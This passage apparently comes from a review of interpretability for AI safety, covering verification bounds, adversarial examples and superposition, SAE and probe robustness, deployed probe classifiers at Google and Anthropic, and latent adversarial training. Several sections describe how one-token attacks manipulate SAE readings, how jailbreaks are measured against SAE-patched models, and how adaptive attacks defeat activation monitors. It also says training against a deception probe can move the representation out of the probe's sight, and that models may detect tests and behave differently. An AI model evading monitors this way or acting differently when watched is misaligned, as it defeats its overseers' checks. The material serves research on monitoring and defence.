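A verifier program proves such a bound by tracking the range of values that each step of the computation can produce. Suppose h is a single number between 0 and 2, and the autoencoder returns 0.9h + 0.1. The error is then 0.1h − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so δ is 0.1. A verifier that used only the separate ranges of h (0 to 2) and the reconstruction (0.1 to 1.9), ignoring that the reconstruction depends on h, would give a bound of 1.9, which is valid but 19 times too loose. Much of the skill in verification lies in avoiding such loose bounds.

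For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved error bounds at every layer, but the errors in later layers were so large that they doubted whether the interpretations there meant anything. Their searches for bad cases also found larger errors in those layers, so a loose verifier was not the only cause. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer with the verifier's bounds in the loss cut the proven error by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 latents would stay in place.

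These guarantees cover one layer at a time and hold only near particular sentences. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from sampled activations because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model. They hope to chain the layers together, but the region they can handle for the retrained GPT-2 layer is still about five times too small for that. They also point out that an accurate dictionary can be incomplete, so it may lack an unsafe feature.

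In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved results about whole models, though very small ones. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This "brute-force proof" gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

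Understanding the mechanism makes a much shorter proof possible. The models attend more to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copy whatever they attend to. Using only part of this explanation, Gross and colleagues got a valid bound by checking just the inputs with at most three different numbers. This proof took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly 4 million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent.

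A proof of this kind assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out does the most damage possible. A mistaken explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. This answers one of the main worries about interpretability, that a wrong explanation can pass its tests.

A guarantee of 95.31 per cent accuracy does not establish that dangerous behaviour is absent. It allows about 787,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, though the models actually gave only about 13,000. A trojan that fired on a single input would be consistent with the guarantee. The method could in principle bound the rate of any behaviour that someone can define precisely, but nobody has a precise definition of deception.

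Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees. The best of the most compact proofs, which used the whole explanation, guaranteed only about 70 per cent. Gross and colleagues attribute this to small errors with no structure they can describe. Suppose 10,000 components each have an error of plus or minus 1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 100. A proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for a total of 10,000. In larger models, such worst-case errors can quickly make a guarantee worthless. Checking every prompt instead is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives more than 6 × 10¹⁸ prompts of just four tokens. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about typical errors, which would not be strict guarantees.

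### Behavioural tests have the same gap

Nanda's main reply to those who want certainty is that black-box methods can't provide it either. The sampling calculation for latents also applies to conversations. If a developer tests 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds none harmful, the upper bound on the harmful share is again 1 in 1,000. This bound fails if the model can detect tests, because the tests are then no longer a random sample of its behaviour in use. Interpretability might help, for instance by revealing that a model passed a test only because it detected the test. Nanda therefore wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several.

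A commenter on *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability* who had worked on Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety agreed that getting guarantees from interpretability looked hopeless. The commenter thought that getting them from any other method looked equally hopeless, because neural networks are too complicated, and that safety plans shouldn't depend on guarantees.

Another commenter pointed out that regulators approve new drugs long before anyone can be sure they are safe in the long term. Only a 20-year study could show for certain that a drug won't kill people after 20 years, but approving drugs sooner has mostly worked. However, regulators have long experience of how medicines fail, and an AI model, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

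## Why small changes to an input can mislead a network

The gaps described so far exist even when nobody is trying to mislead the network, but adversarial inputs are designed to mislead it. For example, in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. People could see no difference, but an image classifier confidently labelled the new picture a gibbon.

One hypothesis, known as the "features" view, is that the noise adds patterns that occur with gibbons in ordinary photographs. Photographs may be full of faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict what the photographs show, and a network will learn to use them. The rival "bugs" view is that the noise exploits an accident of how this network represents images and has nothing to do with gibbons.

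The answer affects how much interpretability can achieve. If the patterns are real, an explanation in terms of fur, ears and other things people recognise will leave out part of what the network relies on, however good the tools are. If the noise exploits an accident, the same explanation could be complete for ordinary photographs but would still fail to predict what the network does under attack.

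### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The main evidence for real patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They considered images of two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f gives each image x a number, scaled so that its average over all images is zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

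useful: the average of y·f(x) is above 0

robust: the average of y·f(x + δ), with the worst δ for each image, is still above 0

Suppose ear shape and a faint texture both average 0.6. If the worst change lowers the average for ear shape by 0.1, to 0.5, ear shape is robust. If it lowers the average for the texture by 0.9, to −0.3, the texture now points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered images, so it doesn't favor ear shape over the texture.

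To test this on real images, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from a set of training images. They used a network trained on adversarial inputs with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in a late layer of that network. The altered image should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. A new classifier trained on these images without adversarial training was accurate and fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the new classifier was accurate but barely robust.

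Their other experiment kept the non-robust features and made everything else misleading. For example, they took a picture of a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat, and stored it with the label "cat". To a person, the training set looks completely mislabelled. They then trained a new classifier on it and tested that classifier on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

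| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The 43.7 per cent in the last row is the most surprising result. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs cats and get everything wrong. The classifier must therefore have learned from something in the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

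The figures show how much a new network can learn from such patterns when it has little else to go on, but they don't measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on them when it can also use ears and tails. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) also found that the alterations contain faint traces of robust features, which explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy with random labels. This objection is weaker for the last row of the table, where the robust features as a whole point to the wrong class.

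Nakkiran (2019) posed a more direct challenge in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing alterations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on the altered images learned almost nothing about ordinary ones, so the alterations worked only because of quirks in one network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result, since they had claimed only that non-robust features were one cause of adversarial inputs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates inputs that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights.

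Other researchers questioned what kind of pattern a non-robust feature is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which these patterns count as useful only if a network can learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are less strange than they look. Some are artefacts of the dataset, but others are small patterns that occur together with recognisable ones, so an interpretability researcher might be able to describe them.

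### How small overlaps add up

Superposition could make a network vulnerable as a side effect of how it represents features. The interference between any two features may be slight, but an attacker can make many of these small effects add up.

Suppose a target feature overlaps 100 others, each at a cosine of 0.1. An attacker may change the input by a total size of d, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. She leaves the target alone and spreads the change evenly over the other 100 features. Each then changes by d/10, because 100 × (d/10)² = d². If she chooses the signs so that every contribution pushes the same way, the target's reading moves by

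100 × 0.1 × d/10 = 0.1 × 10 × d = d

This is as much as she would get by changing the target directly by d. If the target were orthogonal to the other features, its reading would not change. With 400 overlapping features instead of 100, the reading would change by 2d.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the reading typically moves by only about 0.1d. This is one reason a network can work well despite the overlaps. The network can also learn a threshold that suppresses small unwanted readings, but the threshold offers little protection against someone who coordinates 100 contributions so that they add up. The 100 features may be unrelated to the target and to each other, which would explain why the alteration looks like noise.

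Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 on the toy networks they had built to study superposition. They allowed attacks of up to 10 per cent of the average input's size and varied how sparse the features were. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition, because there were also good explanations that did not involve it.

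Casper discussed this result in the ninth post of his 2023 sequence and thought it fitted the rival view at least as well. He noted that it was only a correlation, and that a network that has to learn more features may be easier to attack because the attacker has more features to use. He also distrusted the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons. In many networks, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple this figure without changing any classification. He couldn't find out how Elhage and colleagues had set the starting weights, which usually depend on a layer's width.

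His main objection came from comparing networks of different shapes. He reasoned that a narrow layer has to pack more information into each neuron than a wide one, so deep, narrow networks should be easier to attack than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy. A 2022 paper by Huang and colleagues had found the opposite.

In the comments, one reader responded that the toy networks use the same weights to store features and to read them back, so rescaling the weights changes the output. Elhage and colleagues also had a finer measure that doesn't depend on scale, and it broadly agreed with the coarse one. Casper accepted the clarification. Another reader doubted that superposition predicts anything about narrow networks, since two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons should have similar amounts of it. Casper replied that this depends on whether superposition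 describes whole networks or single layers, and kept his view. The same reader was surprised that Casper had counted the toy networks as evidence for real patterns, because they seemed to explain how bugs could be so common.

### Casper's verdict on the evidence

Casper went through seven kinds of evidence in the post, asking how well each hypothesis could explain them.

| Evidence | If attacks exploit accidents | If attacks exploit real patterns | Casper's verdict |
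|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that make networks robust often make them interpretable, and vice versa | Both could come from training that discourages complicated solutions | The brittle patterns are usually the ones people can't recognise | Inconclusive |
| Attacks on one network often work on another | Networks trained on one task may share mistakes | Networks learn the same patterns | Inconclusive |
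| Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images | The training constrains the network | The network gives up useful patterns | Inconclusive |
| Networks learn from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images | Hard to explain | Expected | Strong evidence for real patterns |
| Nakkiran's alterations teach networks almost nothing | Expected | They appear only when someone designs them | Some evidence for real patterns |
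| Vulnerability rises with superposition | Expected | More features give an attacker more to use | Moderate evidence for real patterns |
| An approximation for very wide networks finds useful but uninterpretable patterns in the data | Actual networks may not use them | Expected | Weak evidence for real patterns |

In his summary line, he called adversarial inputs "definitively" features, but in the post itself he concluded that the truth is probably somewhere in between, though closer to that view. The table supports the milder wording, because only the relabelling experiment gives strong evidence and the superposition row depends on an alternative explanation that nobody had yet tested.

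He concluded that it might be possible to explain fully what a network does, but probably not through features that people can grasp intuitively. Ilyas and colleagues had reached much the same view in 2019. They argued that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, so developers would have to change how they train it.

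### Turning superposition up and down

Casper objected that Elhage and colleagues had found only a correlation. Answering him requires experiments that change superposition and nothing else. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest ones, reported in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains numbers that each count as evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total, so the researchers can recompute the correct answer after any change to the input. The network has to pass everything through a layer of m numbers, so the directions for the classes must overlap if m is smaller than k.

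When m equalled k, the network gave each class its own orthogonal direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Every change that altered the network's answer had also altered the correct answer. Having many features is therefore not enough to make this network vulnerable. When the researchers held m fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. When they forced one class to stay orthogonal to the rest, attacks between other classes did not change that class's inputs. Every number is legitimate evidence for its class, so the task contains no brittle patterns. Overlap between directions can therefore create adversarial inputs without such patterns.

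The experiments also explain why some attacks work on several networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, different training runs arranged the classes differently, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5 per cent of the time. Strong correlations produced nearly the same arrangement every time, and the figure rose to 98 per cent. Networks can therefore share an accidental weakness if correlations in their training data lead to the same arrangement, so Casper was right to treat shared vulnerability as inconclusive.

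The evidence is less direct in real image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between class directions to predict the side effects of an attack. For example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual side effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the network had to compress its ten classes into two numbers, but only 0.16 with ten numbers. Compressing the classes into two numbers also reduced ordinary accuracy from 89 to 59 per cent, though the overlaps grew in the same way in another type of network that lost less accuracy. Side effects are weak evidence about why the attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

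Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 numbers, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. But the amount of superposition didn't fully explain how vulnerable a network was. Networks were less vulnerable when they arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

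Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had made robust to different degrees. At a given sparsity, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They also found that the stronger of two attacks increased the number of active latents in the last stage they studied from about 126 to 351, as they expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. However, reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly, and the activations of a network that had simply stopped using non-robust features would also be easier to reconstruct.

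In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two hypotheses using a toy network with 100 features, 30 strong and 70 faint, and treated the faint ones as non-robust. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly those 70, so it had fewer features to pack together. After ordinary training, it kept all 100 when the features were sparse enough. This result is less surprising given that the strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, so omitting a strong feature adds about 900 times as much squared error. Elimadi says the faint features only approximate what Ilyas and colleagues meant by non-robust features. The toy network also reconstructs its input instead of classifying it.

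The hypotheses may be compatible in another way. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from relabelled images because the alterations activate combinations of features that are useful in ordinary images. If so, a pattern that looks alien could be many recognisable features, each slightly active. That would be more encouraging for interpretability than Casper's conclusion, but neither paper repeated the relabelling experiment to test it.

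### Are robust networks easier to interpret?

If brittle patterns are part of what makes networks hard to understand, removing them should help. Casper cited considerable evidence that it does, nearly all from image models. In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues generated images to activate networks' internal units and found that adversarially trained networks produced much clearer images. They did not use the images for any practical task. Training a network so that maps of the important pixels become cleaner also tends to make it more robust. Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for a simple problem with two overlapping clouds of points. In the worst case, the direction in which a robust classifier is most sensitive lies closer to the line between the clouds' centres than a standard classifier's does, and that line is the difference a person would point to.

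Clear pictures and low reconstruction error don't guarantee a simple mechanism, though. Elimadi tested this in a language model in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (September 2026). Elimadi trained copies of GPT-2 small further on the same billion tokens in the same order. One copy had ordinary training. For the main comparison copy, the robust model, half of the training loss came from inputs that an attack had disturbed. Both could still complete the sentences about Mary and John more than 99 per cent of the time. An attack raised the ordinary model's prediction error by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

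The robust model's activations looked simpler. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed them with 2.65 per cent less error, and 26 per cent fewer latents were active at the important words. Elimadi then ranked the 32,491 connections between components by estimated importance. To test whether the top-ranked connections were sufficient, Elimadi gave the rest activations from a prompt with the names swapped. The table shows how many connections the model needed to recover a given share of its preference for the correct name.

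| Share recovered | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 85 per cent, the robust model's circuit was no smaller than the ordinary model's. At 95 per cent, the ordinary model needed about half of its connections and the robust model about 6 per cent. The advantage at 90 and 95 per cent also appeared in the other three robust models that met Elimadi's criteria, and in a pair trained on different text. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, often doubling from one to the next, so the ratios are approximate.

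This matters most for an audit, but 2,000 connections are still a lot for a person to understand, and Elimadi measured the size of the circuits without testing whether anyone could explain them. The robust model also became worse at another task, predicting a later year in sentences about dates. It scored 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary model. Gorton and Lewis expect this kind of drop in performance if superposition is the main cause of vulnerability, because making a network robust would then require reducing superposition.

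### From images to language models

Most of the evidence that networks use patterns people can't recognise comes from images, and Casper limited his conclusion to "at least" the vision domain. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see. Text has no exact equivalent, because replacing a word is a visible change, and a jailbreak can be a readable request. A language model might still rely on statistical patterns in text that no reader would notice, but the relabelling experiment used photographs, so it can't show how much.

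The interference mechanism is more likely to carry over to language models, because it depends on how a network stores features and not on what they describe. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B has to choose among more than 128,000 tokens using activations with 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for those tokens can't all be orthogonal. ResNet-18 has 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions. The language model therefore has far more opportunity for overlap, though these numbers alone don't show how much of it an attacker could exploit.

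Elimadi's experiment is more direct evidence about language models, but its attacks did not alter any words. They changed the list of numbers that represents each token, by up to a tenth of its average length. A user who can only type text can't make most of these changes. The experiment shows that this kind of training can make one circuit in a small language model more compact, but it did not test whether training against attacks written in words would do the same.

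## How reliable the tools' readings are on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial input can mislead the tool used to interpret a network as well as the network, and sometimes it misleads the tool while the network behaves normally. A tool can also fail without an attacker, because an input differs from the examples researchers used to build it.

### Nearly the same activations, a different reading

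In a JumpReLU SAE, a common design, a latent stays at zero unless its score passes a learned threshold. Suppose latents A and B both have a threshold of 1, and their encoder directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Someone changes one word of the input, and the scores shift slightly:

before: A = 1.05, B = 0.95, so only A is active

after: A = 0.95, B = 1.05, so only B is active

The activation has moved by √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If its length is 20, that is a change of 0.7 per cent, and the model's output will probably stay the same. But anyone reading the labels would see one concept replaced by another. The same change can move the score of a linear probe with weights of length 1 by at most 0.14, so a score of 4 would stay above 3.8.

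A reading can also change because the tool uses activation directions that don't affect later layers, like the disconnected directions that complicate activation patching. An input that alters the activations only along those directions will change the reading but not the output.

### What one changed token does to an SAE

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much an attacker could change SAE readings by replacing or adding a single token. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each of four datasets, they chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts that shared few active latents, such as a harmful request and a harmless one. They then searched for a token that would make one text's reading resemble the other's, or differ from its own original reading.

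For Gemma 2 9B on harmful requests, one token could nearly double the overlap with the unrelated text. When the aim was only to disrupt the reading, just 20 to 30 per cent of the original latents remained among the most active. When Li and colleagues targeted individual latents, they could manipulate more than 60 per cent of them, and they succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts to switch one off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents with the lowest activations, probably because many of these never activate on any input.

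To check whether the model itself had changed, they trained linear probes to detect the general character of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share of cases the probe missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The model's one-line summaries of the texts also rarely reflected the new token.

This is good evidence that SAE readings are more fragile than the information in the activations, but a one-token change is larger than it sounds because many of the texts were short. Texts in two of the four datasets had 10 to 20 tokens, and the news headlines in a third had only 5 to 10, so one token could be a tenth of the text or more. A single word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence, which a probe for its general topic would not register. The attacks targeted the SAE, so the probes' stability is weak evidence of how they would hold up against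 attacks aimed at them.

Li and colleagues also tested non-adversarial changes by having a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Overlap with the original latents fell to between 66 and 73 per cent, depending on the model and SAE, but none of the individual latents they had selected, which were those with the highest or lowest activations, switched on or off. Ordinary rewording therefore seems to change which latents fall just above or below the cutoff, as in the example of A and B, while a deliberate attack can also switch off a strongly active one. A monitor that relies on one strongly active latent may work well for honest users but miss the attackers it is meant to detect.

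### An SAE placed inside the model

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one layer of a running model with an SAE's reconstruction of them and measured whether jailbreaks still worked. Their main experiment covered six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters.

Attacks were designed separately for the plain model and for the version with the SAE. Adding the SAE reduced the median success rate from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent for one kind of attack that uses the model's gradients, and from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent for another kind that does not. The SAE's reconstruction discards part of the activation, and the attacks may have relied on that part. Sparser SAEs gave more protection. Attacks designed for the plain Gemma 2 9B succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time when about 11 latents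 fired per token, and 21.2 per cent when about 310 did.

The position of the SAE mattered even more. In the same model, those attacks succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time with an SAE at layer 5 and 51.4 per cent with one at layer 35. Saiyed and colleagues recommend the middle layers, because an SAE placed very early can disturb ordinary behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, the SAE also raised the success rate of harmful requests with no attack attached from 18.8 to 26.1 per cent.

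On ready-made jailbreak prompts, the SAE's measured benefit depended on how the answers were judged. One automatic judge put the average success rate at 23.2 per cent without the SAE and 16.0 per cent with it. Another put the rates at 44.8 and 41.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. A third method, which checked only for refusals, counted about 96 per cent of attempts as successes with or without the SAE.

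Saiyed and colleagues argue that the SAE does more than hide the gradient, since an attacker can still compute it. This argument is inconclusive, because a latent that is switched off passes no gradient back, and their measurements show gradient-based attacks getting stuck. The lower success rate of attacks that don't use gradients is better evidence. These results don't make the SAE's labels more trustworthy, because a reconstruction can block an attack on the model while still letting the attacker change which latents fire.

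### Accurate in testing, wrong in use

A detector with an almost perfect test score can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained this by distinguishing three things a detector can learn: noise, which is peculiar to the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold throughout the data the researchers collected but not elsewhere; and the true signal. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set exposes a detector that has learned noise, but not one that has learned a spurious correlation, because the correlation holds in both sets.

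Researchers training detectors of harmful intent found that all their harmful examples were instructions, and only their harmless set contained questions. Suppose a detector learned to add 3 points for harmful content, subtract 4 for a question mark, and flag any total above zero. It would score harmful instructions at 3 and harmless questions at −4, so it would classify every test example correctly. But it would score a harmful question at −1 and fail to flag it.

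### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If each SAE latent stands for one concept, a detector built from a few relevant latents should have less opportunity to pick up irrelevant patterns than a linear probe that uses every coordinate. Smith and colleagues tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B, training detectors on 4,046 examples and evaluating them on 3,850 unfamiliar examples from other datasets. These included harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. They also included innocent tasks containing harmful-looking text, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in that text.

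Smith and colleagues scored each detector by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. A plain linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 latents was nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what they had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

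Part of the problem was that SAEs discard information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction lost 0.0018 of AUC on familiar test data but 0.048 on unfamiliar data. A developer who checked the reconstruction only on familiar data would have seen almost no loss.

Smith and colleagues discovered the question-mark problem by inspecting SAE latents, and fixing it helped the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. The comparison also covers only one concept, whose boundaries depend on who labels the examples.

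Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a much wider comparison, with 113 datasets ranging from sentence grammar to the sports athletes play. They tested whether adding SAE probes to several ordinary kinds of probe improved performance, choosing the best method for each dataset on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was chosen for 14 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The results were similar when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, the SAE probes often generalised worse than plain logistic regression.

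In one failure that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent fired most strongly on the English and not at all on the French. Its automatic label, "mentions of living rooms", left out the restriction to English. Removing latents that looked irrelevant improved results on two of the shifted tasks, but only by 0.024 and 0.052, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of the failures.

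They did find a case that favoured an SAE. One latent appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it outperformed the ordinary probe on examples that a grammar dataset had labelled wrongly. An SAE trains without those labels, so errors in them can't cause it to learn the wrong concept. But logistic regression could also reveal that the dataset contained errors.

Another apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank when they were compared with stronger ordinary probes. When SAE probes could combine information from all the tokens in a text and ordinary probes used only the last one, SAE probes outperformed them on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. That fell to 8.7 per cent once ordinary probes could combine tokens too. These results count against the SAEs of 2025 as detectors, but they don't show how useful SAEs are for noticing things nobody had thought to look for.

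### Probes in deployed systems

Google has since put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers changed how the probes combine scores from different tokens.

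A simple probe takes the average over all tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and every other token scores −1:

100-token prompt: (50 × 4 − 50 × 1)/100 = 1.5

10,000-token prompt: (50 × 4 − 9,950 × 1)/10,000 = −0.975

The passage is the same, but the harmless text in the long prompt outweighs it. Using the highest single score avoids this but causes more false alarms. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, a 100,000-token prompt has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. One of the new designs uses roughly the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. The harmful passage still scores 4, while one harmless token scoring 8 among tokens scoring −1 gives an average of only −0.1.

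The best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model reading the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the two gave a lower error rate than either alone, though with wide error bars. In the combination, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model, which handled 8 per cent of prompts in one setting. Kramár and colleagues say that jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remain only partly solved.

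*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar use of probes at Anthropic. A linear probe screens every exchange for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. On real traffic the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for the previous generation. It also used less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

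Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system, and none found a single strategy that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. This result is for the whole system, of which the probe is only one part. Paid testers can also miss things. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the testing programme broke an earlier version that had no probes and had survived the programme. The probe and the separate classifier seem to make different mistakes, so an attacker has to mislead both at once.

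Attackers have defeated activation monitors by optimising against them. Kramár and colleagues found that their own improvements to such monitors did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Training a model against its own monitor

If a probe detects deception, it is tempting to train the model until the probe stops firing. The developer would add the probe's score to the training loss:

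loss = task loss + β × probe score

Training can lower the probe score either by removing the deception or by changing how the model represents deception, so that the probe no longer detects it.

Suppose a behaviour depends on the sum of two activations, h₁ + h₂, and the probe reads only h₁. At first h = (1, 0), so the sum is 1 and the probe reads 1. If training moves the model to h = (0, 1), the sum and the behaviour stay the same, but the probe reads 0. The penalty disappears, and the developer can no longer use the probe to detect the behaviour. This can happen without any intent to hide the behaviour. Gradient descent follows whichever change lowers the loss most easily, and when the behaviour helps with the task, changing the representation may be easier than removing the behaviour.

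A developer can train a new probe afterwards, and in this example it would find h₂. But if that probe is also added to the loss, the same pressure applies to it. Keeping one monitor out of training is safer, although using its results to choose between models can also make it less reliable. For example, if 20 candidate models all have the fault and the monitor has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing it in each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. A developer who keeps retraining until the monitor flags nothing may simply be selecting a model whose fault it misses.

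How often this would happen in a real model is an empirical question. Training against a probe could work well where the behaviour is easy to unlearn and the representation is hard to change, but the developer needs evidence other than the probe's readings to confirm that it worked.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, which Casper favoured in 2023 as a way of dealing with deception, uses a model's internals without rewarding a quiet monitor. The developer looks for the disturbance of the model's activations that does the most damage to its answer, then trains the weights to give the right answer anyway. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, state the goal in a form equivalent to this:

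min over θ of the average of [ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x; h + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for the correct output, and ℓ for the loss. The activations at the chosen layer are h, and δ is a disturbance no larger than ε. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary inputs, the second rewards correct answers under the worst disturbance, and λ sets the balance between them.

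For a simple case, suppose the model answers correctly when a score w·h is positive, with w = (3, 4) and a current score of 2. If ε is 0.5, the worst disturbance points directly against w:

δ = −0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (−0.3, −0.4)

It lowers the score by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong. Training then has to raise the original score or make it less sensitive to h. In a real network, the developer has no formula for the worst δ and so approximates it by taking repeated steps up the gradient.

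Searching over activations is easier than searching over words because activations, unlike words, can change by any amount. But it still takes a lot of computation. With eight search steps, finding the disturbance takes about two thirds of the computation in training. He et al. reduced this by searching on a copy of the model without the quarter of the MLP neurons that they estimated mattered least. They also trained only a small correction to the activations, with 0.0118 per cent as many parameters as the model. Together these changes saved an average of 29.6 per cent of the computation per training step, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness. They worked on language models used as classifiers. Defending only the last token helped little, because attention carries disturbances forward from earlier tokens.

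Elimadi's robust GPT-2 small gives an idea of the possible gain. It was trained with a closely related method that disturbs the model's input instead of its later layers. An attack raised its prediction error only about a fifth as much as the ordinary model's, though the robust model got worse at another task.

A developer can use this training to try to remove a behaviour without first identifying the mechanism behind it, but the training doesn't reveal what that mechanism was. If a model stops inserting vulnerabilities after this training, the developer can't tell whether the mechanism has disappeared or would return under a disturbance larger than ε, or at a layer the training didn't cover. The formula also requires a correct output y for every example, so training can't directly penalise a kind of misconduct that the developer doesn't recognise as wrong. Because the training changes the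 weights, the developer also has to recheck any existing probes.

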